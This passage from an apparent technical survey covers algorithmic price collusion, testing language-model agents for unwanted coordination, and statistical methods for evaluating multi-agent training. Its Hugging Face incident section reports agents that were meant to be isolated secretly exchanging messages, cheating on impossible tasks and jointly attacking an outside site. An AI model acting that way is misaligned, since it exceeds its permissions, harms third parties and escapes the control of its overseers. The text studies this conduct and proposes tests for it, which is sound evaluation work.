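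The average profit gain was 0.85 in the main setting and ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation. The programs broke ties in favour of the lowest price, so a default like the one that distorted the predator–prey comparison cannot easily explain these gains.

High profits do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which sellers held back output, which raised prices. The effect was even larger when the sellers had no memory and ignored future profits, even though collusion cannot be a rational strategy for such sellers.

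### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues intervened:

1. They let both programs settle on their usual prices.
2. For one period, they forced one seller to undercut the other, at the price that would earn it the most in that period.
3. From the next period on, both programs again followed the policies they had learned.

The other seller responded by cutting its own price, which economists call a punishment. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the deviating seller's total profit, with later profits discounted, by 3% to 4% on average.

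After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period before prices recovered. This further drop makes sense as a punishment, but would not be expected if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point.

Like the intervention test for messages, the forced cut rules out a common cause, such as a change in costs or demand that affects both sellers.

Further checks support the same conclusion. When the programs had no memory, and so could not respond to a price cut, the profit gain was modest, only slightly larger than the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. As the programs gave less weight to future profits, the gain fell from over 0.8 to 0.16, although it rose a little again when they ignored the future almost entirely. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible reply to each program's final policy. In about half the sessions both programs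 were already playing it, and on average they lost only 0.2% by not doing so, which means they had little to gain from lower prices.

The individual policies were much harder to interpret. The usual prices and the size of the punishments varied from session to session, so averaging policies across sessions would give an almost flat line at fairly competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore suggest studying policies in the pairs that learned together.

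### Rivals from different training runs

After the forced cut, each program still faces the rival it trained with. Companies would normally train their programs separately before using them in the market, so the programs would meet unfamiliar rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this by pairing programs from different runs, as in cross-play. They used the same kind of market and learning method, with 20 prices and eight levels of cost. Judging by the published counts, they trained 250 pairs at each cost level.

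The programs had average profit gains between 0.70 and 0.87 with their training partners. With partners trained from a different seed but with the same costs, the gain fell to about zero and stayed there no matter how long the programs played without further learning. This incompatibility between separately trained partners, which severely lowers a Hanabi team's score, protects customers here by preventing unwanted coordination.

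Eschenbaum and colleagues traced the failure to how the programs behave away from their usual prices. They compared two pairs that had settled on the same high price. One pair returned to it from any starting point, while the other could get stuck elsewhere. When the researchers matched one program from each pair, the new pairs ended up at several other prices, but never at the original one.

The programs' gain also fell, by 72% on average, when they faced rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners, and much of what remained went to the seller with lower costs. Calvano and colleagues trained sellers with unequal costs together and still found a gain of 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, so unequal costs alone do not prevent collusion. Facing an unexpected rival appears to matter more than the difference in costs.

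The forced cut and the exchange of partners separate different explanations:

| Why prices are high | Response to a forced price cut | Prices with a rival from another run |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy that works with many rivals | Rival cuts its price, then both recover | Stay high |
| A convention of one training run | Rival cuts its price, then both recover | Usually fall |
| A failure to learn to compete | No consistent punishment | Can stay high |

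The results of Calvano and colleagues count against the last explanation, and those of Eschenbaum and colleagues favour the second. The evidence against a failure to learn is weaker for the low-cost sellers in the later study. Almost every price available to them was above the competitive level, so even two sellers choosing prices at random would earn more than competitive profits. At high costs, sellers choosing at random would earn less than competitive profits, yet the trained pairs still had gains of at least 0.70.

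### High prices that survive a change of partner

Collusion can return if the programs keep learning after they meet. When Eschenbaum and colleagues allowed this, each seller's average gain eventually recovered to between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on the two sellers' costs. But learning was slow. The original training took more than two million rounds on average, or almost four years at one price change a minute. The researchers consider such learning unlikely to be practical in a real market.

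They then looked for a design that would keep prices high with an unfamiliar rival. They let each program see only its own previous price, so it could not learn a detailed response to one partner. In some settings, mainly those with high costs, prices rose well above the competitive level in training and stayed there after the programs switched partners.

Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion, but it does not fit Calvano and colleagues' definition, which requires a punishment for undercutting. Once learning stops, a program that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond to a cut. Profits also fell when the programs kept learning, which suggests that the high prices came at least partly from a failure to compete. Customers would pay too much either way, but a rival that noticed that the program cannot respond could undercut it, so these high prices might not last.

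Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch how companies design their programs as well as how the programs behave in the market. Rival companies could train their programs separately and still collude if they had agreed on what the programs may observe. If two companies each bought one program of a trained pair from the same supplier, those programs would not need to work with any they had not trained with.

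### Few tests for language-model agents

Evaluations of language-model agents have focused on failures to cooperate. A student survey, whose newest sources date from 2025, found 32 papers that test several language-model agents together. Of these, 26 measured failures to coordinate on a shared goal, and only five measured collusion, which the survey defines as cooperation in undesirable circumstances. About half covered conflicts between agents with different goals, and some papers fall into more than one category.

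All five collusion papers used party games, such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which secret teams try to mislead the other players. These games can show whether models are able to collude, but they are poor evidence of whether models would collude at work, because deceiving other players is part of the game.

The survey also compared the papers with the dangers that AI companies list in their safety policies, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Three papers measured persuasion, one measured the ability to operate independently and one measured AI research skills. No paper covered the other dangers. The search may have missed some work, because it relied mainly on the first 500 Google Scholar results and one person did all the sorting, with a language model as the first filter.

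Newer benchmarks may not have filled the gap. CooperBench and TeamBench, both from 2026, test whether agents can finish a job that the evaluator wants done. TeamBench counts how often agents step outside their roles, but it doesn't measure whether they help each other do so. An evaluator could adapt the forced price cut for language models to see whether the other agents move toward or away from the unwanted outcome.

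### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, large-scale unwanted coordination appeared outside any test designed to find it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It meant them to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated instead. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its staff worked on the investigation with a member of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

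OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR says agents from other companies have also improvised message boards in other incidents.

Individual scores could misrepresent such a group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. An evaluator who saw only those agents' results would record failures, even if those failures had helped the group.

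METR believes that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even with much more time. METR did not base this judgement on a controlled comparison with isolated agents. It says it would need more experiments to know how hard the milestones were, and it had no access to the model most of the agents ran on. Its data covered only agents that had used the message board, so the many thousands of others cannot serve as a comparison either. The agents that used the board were also unusual, because many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

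Many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, so the incident does not show that they would have passed separate tests. Testing one isolated agent on an impossible task might have revealed part of the problem, but it could not have measured how much the agents' contact with each other added.

A controlled study could measure unwanted coordination by giving the same model the same tasks in a closed simulation and randomly assigning agents to three conditions. Agents would work alone, receive a fixed set of prerecorded messages, or communicate with each other live. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of the messages, and comparing the last two would show what the agents add by responding to each other.

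### Coordination or a common cause?

Agents can also behave alike without influencing each other. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had similar instructions and worked on the same benchmark, so many may have tried the same thing independently.

A common cause cannot explain everything, because the agents exchanged messages and assigned work to each other. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But receiving an assignment does not show that an agent would have acted differently without it. Both the model's general tendencies and messages from other agents could have contributed to any particular agent's behavior.

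Training may have been another common cause. OpenAI says it keeps agents apart in most training and evaluation settings, but in some cases lets them delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. One researcher told METR that such training might explain why the agents cooperated so readily, but METR did not investigate this. If the researcher is right, the agents used a skill that OpenAI had wanted them to have, but in a situation where it was unwanted.

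The remedy for unwanted coordination depends on its cause. Cutting off communication should help if the agents depend on each other's messages. If every copy tends to make the same bad choice when run alone, isolating them will not remove the tendency, and the developer has to change the model.

### Too many groups to test

A joint test gives little evidence about groups the evaluator did not try. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so even group size changes the result. Rare combinations that cause problems are also easy to miss. If 1 pairing in 100 causes a problem, an evaluator who tests 50 random pairings has a 61% chance of finding none, and would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

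The number of possible groups also grows quickly. Ten different agents make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Eschenbaum and colleagues limited their computations by pairing programs with the same run number. With 250 runs on each side, this means testing 250 of the 62,500 possible pairs. That is enough to estimate an average, but it could easily miss an unusual pair that still colludes.

Each group can also take a lot of work to examine. A seller's table of values grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to more than 750,000 with four. With language models, much of that work is finding out what the agents did. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to study one incident. The team had about 1,300 records of individual agents, and most were so long that it had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes.

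These costs are a reason to choose groups carefully. A regulator could start with the programs that already compete in the same market, and a company could start with the agents that share its computers. The company should include agents that are supposed to be isolated, because testing only OpenAI's intended teams would have missed the group that attacked Hugging Face.

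## Confidence intervals when comparing team-training algorithms

Teams trained with the same algorithm usually get different scores, because both training and testing involve chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Before calculating one, an evaluator has to decide whether the true value means the average score of one trained team or the average over all the teams the algorithm could produce.

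### One trained team or the whole algorithm

Suppose an algorithm for the two-lever game produces a pair that always matches in 80% of training runs, and a pair that pulls at random in the other 20%. Its average score is 0.9. An evaluator who trains only one pair and gets a matching one will see it score 1 in every test episode. Running a million episodes would measure that pair's score precisely, but would still give only one observation of what the algorithm produces.

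An operator about to deploy a particular team needs a confidence interval for that team, and more test episodes will narrow it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) calculates this kind of interval by testing each policy on 100 episodes and resampling the episodes, and it makes no claim about how results vary between seeds. A researcher who claims that one algorithm trains better teams than another needs more training runs.

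Krishnamachari's *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines the *unit of analysis* as what counts as one independent observation. Counting related observations as if they were independent is *pseudoreplication*. For example, one run that simulates a million data packets is one unit observed a million times. For a claim about a training algorithm, the unit is the training run. A run that produces a team of five agents is still one unit because the agents learned together.

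*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule to methods that search for situations in which a trained team fails. It runs each search 25 times and reduces each run to one average reward before any statistical test.

Repeating the training may not capture all the randomness in a result. *GARDEN* (2026) presents a system that designs reward functions for teams. The researchers developed each reward once and trained with it from 10 seeds. They note that the seeds capture how much training varies under that reward, but not how much the reward would change if the system designed it again.

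### How runs and episodes add up

Suppose an evaluator trains $S$ teams and tests each for $E$ episodes. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the teams' true scores, and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the standard deviation of one team's results from episode to episode. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,E}$$

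More episodes shrink only the second term, whereas more runs shrink both. With $\sigma_{\text{run}}=0.10$ and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}=0.40$, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is:

| Test design | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 32 episodes each | 160 | 0.055 |
| 5 runs, 320 episodes each | 1,600 | 0.046 |
| 10 runs, 32 episodes each | 320 | 0.039 |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error more than testing each team on ten times as many episodes. Even with unlimited episodes, five runs would leave a standard error of 0.045. But test episodes usually take much less compute than training, so it makes sense to use enough of them to keep the second term small.

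An evaluator who treats the 160 episodes in the first design as independent gets a standard error of 0.033, which is 40% too small. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to average each team's episodes into one *run score* and do all further calculations with the $S$ run scores, because their spread includes both kinds of variation.

The same quantities show how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two algorithms at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

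$$S\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the run scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, measured a $\sigma$ of about 0.05 between its own runs. That means 16 runs per algorithm to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. In the example above, $\sigma$ is 0.12 with 32 episodes per run, so a difference of 0.10 would take 24 runs of each algorithm.

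### An interval from five run scores

Suppose five training runs score 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.86. The usual method is the *t interval*:

1. Calculate the mean, which is 0.74, and the standard deviation $s$, which is 0.089.
2. Divide $s$ by $\sqrt5$ to get the standard error, 0.040.
3. Look up the multiplier for five observations in a table of Student's *t* distribution. It is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.
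4. Add and subtract $2.78\times0.040=0.11$. The interval is 0.63 to 0.85.

This method assumes that run scores roughly follow a bell curve. The *bootstrap* avoids that assumption by using the observed scores as a stand-in for all the scores the algorithm could produce:

1. Draw five scores at random from the five observed, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate their mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

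For the same five scores, the bootstrap interval is 0.67 to 0.81, about a third narrower than the *t* interval. It is misleadingly narrow because so few scores tend to understate the true spread, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for that. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap in general but prefers the *t* interval with fewer than about eight runs, provided its assumption is reasonable.

When a percentile bootstrap resamples the scores from three runs, all three draws pick the lowest score one time in 27, or 3.7% of the time, and the highest score equally often. This is more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the 95% interval stretches from the lowest score to the highest. If each run is equally likely to land above or below the true mean, all three land on the same side a quarter of the time, and the interval covers the true mean only 75% of the time.

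*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares ways of training language-model agents, uses a two-level bootstrap that resamples the three training seeds and then the test items within each seed. This treats the seeds as the main source of uncertainty, but the paper describes the intervals' coverage as only approximate because there are three seeds.

Neither method can account for a kind of result that is missing from the runs. In the lever example, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five runs produce matching pairs. Every run then scores 1, and both intervals shrink to the single point 1, although the true average is 0.9. *CRAX* (2026) found a milder version of this in single-agent training on simulated control tasks. The researchers trained every method with 20 seeds and checked how wide the interval would have been with fewer. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the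 mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs had similar scores by chance.

### Combining several tasks

Most benchmarks contain many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) show how to use all the tasks together when there are few runs of each. They studied single agents playing Atari video games, but their methods need only one score per run, so they also apply to team returns. The scores must first be on a common scale, such as 0 to 1.

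The *stratified bootstrap* resamples runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its original number of runs. It then calculates the summary of interest from all the resampled scores and repeats the process thousands of times. With 3 runs on each of 26 games, the summary uses 78 scores, so it is much more stable than the result for any one game.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by training one algorithm 200 times. They repeatedly drew a small number of these runs and counted how often the interval contained the value calculated from all 200. The intervals were reliable with 10 runs per game. With three, they were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that evaluators may need to set the nominal level above 95% to get 95% coverage. Adding tasks does not solve this problem, because resampling three scores reproduces, on average, only two-thirds of their variance in every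 task. For a simple average over many tasks with three runs each, a nominal 95% interval would therefore cover the true value about 89% of the time.

The stratified bootstrap also treats the list of tasks as fixed, so its interval reflects how the result might change if someone trained new agents on the same tasks, but not if they used different tasks.

As a summary, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it out for $n$ scores sorted from lowest to highest:

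$$\text{IQM}=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(j)},\qquad k=\lfloor n/4\rfloor$$

With nine runs, $k$ is 2, so the interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the other five. One extreme score can't dominate the result, as it can with the mean, and the confidence interval is usually narrower than the median's.

For teams, ignoring extreme scores can hide the failures that matter most. If six of eight lever pairs match and two pull at random, the mean is 0.875 but the interquartile mean is 1. A team that cannot coordinate at all on one task in four could have the same interquartile mean as a team that does moderately well on those tasks. An evaluator can guard against this with a *performance profile*, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend. It plots, for every score, the share of runs that exceeded it. For the eight lever pairs, the profile would show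 that a quarter of the runs scored no more than 0.5.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on the same task. The evaluator estimates it by comparing every run of X with every run of Y on each task, counting ties as half, and averaging over the tasks. If X scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on a task and Y scores 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85, X wins six of the nine comparisons, so the estimate for that task is 0.67. This measure is easy to interpret but ignores the size of the improvement. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to a benchmark of 16 games, several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of holding in a new pair of runs.

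### A reference protocol for teams

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) adapted these tools to teams in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, after reviewing 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. Reported scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, differed greatly between papers on the same task, even when the software version and training length were the same. Researchers therefore cannot safely copy a competing algorithm's score from another paper.

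Many of the papers used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 23 small battles, called maps, in which the team controls one side. Researchers chose which maps to use. To show the effect of this choice, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original data, which had five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX did better than VDN, an algorithm that adds up the agents' separate value estimates. They then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common choice in the literature. On these six, the two algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose 6 maps from 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has many chances to find a favourable set, and a confidence interval computed from only those maps would not show that they were chosen this way.

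Gorsane and colleagues recommend the following default procedure:

1. Use a fixed set of tasks, ideally one that the benchmark's designers have specified.
2. Train each algorithm 10 times on each task. Train for 2 million steps if the algorithm can reuse old experience, or 20 million if it learns only from its current policy.
3. Every 10,000 steps, pause and test the team for 32 episodes. Report the mean return with a 95% interval.
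4. Take the best joint policy found during training and test it for another 320 episodes.
5. Rescale these final scores to between 0 and 1 on each task, and arrange them in a table with one row per run and one column per task.
6. From this table, calculate the interquartile mean with a 95% stratified bootstrap interval, the probability of improvement and the performance profiles.
7. Publish all settings, code and raw scores.

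The bootstrap in step 6 resamples training runs, so its interval reflects uncertainty about the algorithm. If a researcher follows the instructions for step 3 literally and calculates the interval over test episodes, it reflects uncertainty about the teams already trained and will usually be too narrow for comparing algorithms.

The protocol also reports only self-play scores, which come from teams whose members trained together, so the ordinary Hanabi agents that played badly with partners from other runs would score very well. Atif and colleagues object that the protocol compares algorithms only with each other and never with random play, so it would not catch a difference caused by a programming default, such as the tie-breaking rule that decided the winner in their predator–prey study.

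### Why the best checkpoint needs new episodes

Step 4 of the protocol prevents the upward bias that comes from reporting the best of many test scores. Researchers save copies of the team's policies, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals during training. Saving and testing one every 10,000 steps over 2 million steps gives 200 checkpoints. Suppose that all 200 have a true score of 0.70 and that single episodes again have a standard deviation of 0.40. An average over 32 episodes then has a standard error of 0.07, and the highest of the 200 averages will be about 0.89 by luck alone.

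If the researcher reports that average, the score is about 0.19 too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes this bias, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over. With 320 new episodes, the standard error is 0.02. If some checkpoints are better than others, the chosen team's new score still includes the real part of its lead.

The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and the noise in each test, so it can favour whichever algorithm the researcher tested more often. For example, the paper that introduced the CURL algorithm reported maximum scores from training on Atari games and claimed an advantage over another algorithm, DER. Agarwal and colleagues found that DER, when scored the same way, did far better than CURL's published results. Their own comparison also strongly favoured DER.

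Averaging over runs before choosing a checkpoint reduces the bias. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) tests each algorithm at 41 checkpoints, with 100 episodes for each of 10 seeds, and reports the checkpoint with the highest average over all the seeds. If the checkpoints were equally good and the episode noise were the same as in the example above, choosing the highest average would raise the reported score by only about 0.03, and re-testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would remove that bias.

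### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Papers from the last two years vary widely in how they report uncertainty, though a few examples can't establish which practice is most common. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, a 2024 review of team training from recorded data, found that papers most often used five seeds and that many claims were based only on which algorithm had the highest average.

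Using five seeds remains common. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports means with 95% intervals over five seeds. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) also uses five seeds, but reports 75% intervals. *MARPO* (2025) reports standard deviations over five seeds in some experiments and three in others. *GARDEN* reports standard errors over 10 seeds.

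A reader who sees "±" in a table therefore needs to check what it means. For the five run scores used earlier, all of these are correct:

| What follows the "±" | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
| 75% *t* interval | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.74 ± 0.09 |
| 95% *t* interval | 0.74 ± 0.11 |

If a paper gives the standard deviation and the number of runs, readers can calculate the confidence interval. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that its method won 97.8 ± 1.5% of battles on one StarCraft map and the next best method won 95.2 ± 1.8%. The ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds. The standard error of the 2.6-point lead is $\sqrt{(1.5^2+1.8^2)/5}=1.05$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.0 points. On a harder map the lead was 10.8 points, with an interval from about 5 to 16. The evidence for an improvement is much stronger on the harder map, even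 though the standard deviations there are larger.

Researchers also still choose their own maps. *QSIM* (2026) uses eight StarCraft maps that its authors selected to cover a range of difficulty. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) uses nearly 20 maps and reports that six earlier methods were each tested on 4 to 11. A larger set reduces the risk that results depend on a lucky choice of maps, and fixing the set in advance would remove that risk.

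Using too few seeds can affect claims about how teams coordinate as well as about their scores. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (2026) compares the roles agents learn in StarCraft with predictions from theory. Early results seemed to contradict the theory in two places, but both contradictions disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with five seeds.

### Comparing two algorithms directly

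Readers often compare two algorithms by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If they don't, the difference is usually real, but overlapping intervals don't show that the algorithms are equally good. Suppose X scores 0.80 and Y scores 0.70, each with a 95% interval of ±0.06. The intervals overlap between 0.74 and 0.76. If the runs are independent, the margin of error for the difference is $\sqrt{0.06^2+0.06^2}\approx0.085$, so its interval runs from 0.015 to 0.185 and excludes zero. For the true scores to be equal within the overlap, X's estimate would have to be too high and Y's too low at the same time, which is less likely than either error alone. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise calculating an interval for the difference.

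The interval may be narrower if the runs come in pairs. When both algorithms use the same seed, some of the luck may affect them equally and cancel out in the difference. With $S$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y}{S}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores across seeds. If both have the same standard deviation and $\rho$ is 0.9, pairing reduces the standard error by about two-thirds.

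Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that learns its tax policy. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. In one setting, the option reduced the Gini index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027, while the interval that ignored the pairing was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

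The two versions in that study were nearly the same program, and Sharma suggests that a given seed led both toward the same kind of tax policy. Two training algorithms with different networks may have much less in common, so pairing their runs by seed helps only if the seed controls something that affects both. In the predator–prey study of Atif and colleagues, the seed fixes the obstacles' positions, so paired results come from the same map. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), however, the program never passed the seeds 1, 2 and 3 to its random number generators. The three runs are still independent, so ordinary intervals remain valid, but matching run 1 of one algorithm with run 1 of another would be no better than matching runs at random.

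If the scores turn out to be unrelated, pairing would make the interval about 20% wider on average, because the *t* multiplier is 2.78 for five paired differences and 2.31 for two separate groups of five. The evaluator should choose the analysis before seeing which interval is more favourable.

To bootstrap paired results, the evaluator resamples the differences and keeps each pair intact, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Networked Agents in the Dark* instead describes repeatedly drawing one run from each algorithm and recording the difference. The resulting interval shows how much single runs differ, rather than the uncertainty in the average difference. It does not shrink toward the average difference as the number of runs grows, so the test could miss a real improvement however many seeds the researchers used.

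### Showing that two algorithms are equally good

A test may find "no significant difference" only because there were too few runs. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bolds the best result for each task and every result that is not significantly different from it. This is more cautious than bolding only the highest average, but a method with very erratic results is more likely to be bolded than a consistent method with the same average.

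To show that two algorithms are equally good, the evaluator needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Krishnamachari recommends setting it before the experiment and then checking whether the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within it. With a margin of 0.05, an interval from −0.03 to 0.02 shows equivalence. An interval from −0.12 to 0.14 does not, although it includes zero, because the difference could still be large in either direction. To show only that an algorithm that uses less compute is not much worse, only the lower end of the interval has to stay within the margin.

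By this standard, the Yokai results of Wolski and colleagues would show equivalence with a margin of 0.5 points but not with a margin of 0.2, because they are compatible with a real difference of about 0.3 points between implementations.

Showing that two algorithms are equivalent can take many training runs. With the run and episode variation from the earlier example and a margin of 0.05, an evaluator would need nearly 50 runs of each algorithm, even if their average scores came out exactly equal.

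### Many comparisons and few seeds

If two algorithms are equally good, a test at the 5% level will find a significant difference one time in 20. With 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies every *p*-value by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection against false findings but can detect more real differences. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not below 0.05.

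With few seeds, it can be impossible for any result to stay significant after these corrections. Suppose an evaluator trains algorithms X and Y on the same five seeds, and X beats Y on all five. The *exact signed-rank test* gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if each difference were equally likely to favour either algorithm. There are $2^5=32$ possible patterns of wins and losses. The two most extreme are five wins for X and five wins for Y, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is $2/32=0.0625$. Five paired seeds therefore can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level with this test, however large the differences are. With 10 seeds, the minimum is $2/1024$, or about 0.002.

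A *t* test has no such minimum, but with five seeds it depends heavily on the assumption that the differences follow a bell curve. A rank test for unpaired runs can also go lower. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), all five runs under one set of rules for simulated agents scored higher than any of the five runs without rules, on each of four measures. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the *p*-value is $2/252=0.0079$. After correction for 15 comparisons, it rises to 0.12. Although the groups were separated by at least 4.9 standard deviations on each measure, there were too few seeds to reach significance after the correction.

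Researchers can check for this problem before training anything. With 10 paired seeds, the smallest *p*-value the exact test can produce remains significant under Holm's method only if there are at most 25 tests. The largest group of tests that Atif and colleagues describe has 24, just within this limit. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also has 10 paired seeds and makes 21 comparisons in one group and 63 in another. As the paper notes, results from the exact test can remain significant after correction only in the smaller group.

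A consistent pattern across tasks can be informative even if no single comparison is conclusive on its own. In *Cooperating with Future Collaborators*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a new training signal to several algorithms for teams whose members start work at different times. Average task completion was higher with the signal in all 60 comparisons, by a mean of 14.1%. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, although comparisons that share an algorithm or an environment are not independent evidence.

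The most direct remedy is to name one main comparison in advance, as Krishnamachari advises, so that it needs no correction. If all the comparisons matter equally, even a few more seeds can help a lot, because each additional pair halves the exact test's smallest possible *p*-value. For the 63 traffic comparisons, 12 seeds would have been enough for a significant result to be possible.

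## Uncertainty when every score involves two trained agents

The intervals in the last section were computed from scores that each depend on one training run, whereas a cross-play score depends on two. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but their scores are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them. If one run learns an unusual convention, all nine of its scores fall.

### How much 45 pairs are worth

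With $S$ runs there are $N=S(S-1)/2$ pairs. The variance of their average score is the sum of the covariances between every two pair scores, divided by $N^2$. Take any one pair:

- Its covariance with itself is $\zeta_2$, the variance of a single pair's score.
- It shares one run with $2(S-2)$ other pairs. Given the shared run, the two partners are independent of each other, so the two scores vary together only because some runs do better than others with an average partner. The covariance is $\zeta_1$, the variance of a run's average score over all possible partners.
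- It shares no run with the remaining pairs, so those covariances are zero.

Adding these up gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\overline{XP})=\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\Bigl[2(S-2)\,\zeta_1+\zeta_2\Bigr]$$

Statisticians call an average over all possible pairs a *U-statistic*, and this is its standard variance formula.

Suppose that something in the training program favours lever A, so a run settles on A with probability 0.8 and on B otherwise. Two runs match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, which is the expected cross-play score. A run that always pulls A matches 80% of partners and a run that always pulls B matches 20%, so $\zeta_1=0.8\times0.2\times(0.8-0.2)^2=0.0576$. A single pair scores 1 or 0, so $\zeta_2=0.68\times0.32=0.2176$. With ten runs, the standard errors are:

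| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 45 pairs, wrongly treated as independent | 0.070 |
| 45 pairs, allowing for shared runs | 0.159 |
| 5 pairs with no run in common | 0.209 |

Training more runs makes the mistake worse, because the correct standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, while the wrong one shrinks with the number itself. With 100 runs, the correct standard error is 0.048 and the wrong one is 0.007.

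### Pairs with no run in common

Forkel and colleagues point out that most cross-play studies calculate the standard error as if all the scores were independent. This biases the standard error but not the average. They propose using each run in only one pair (run 1 with run 2, run 3 with run 4, and so on) and applying the ordinary formulas to the results.

How much precision disjoint pairs lose depends on what makes the scores vary. If a pair's score is the sum of the two runs' skills, $\zeta_2=2\zeta_1$, and disjoint pairs are exactly as precise as all the pairs. If conventions matter more than skill, disjoint pairs lose a lot of precision. In the lever example, 18 runs scored in disjoint pairs are about as informative as 10 runs scored in all their pairs.

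The result also depends on which runs are paired. The most likely outcome of ten lever runs is eight that pull A and two that pull B. If the two B runs are paired with each other, all five disjoint pairs match, and the evaluator reports a score of 1 with no uncertainty. Otherwise, three of the five pairs match and the score is 0.6. An evaluator should therefore fix the pairing before seeing any results.

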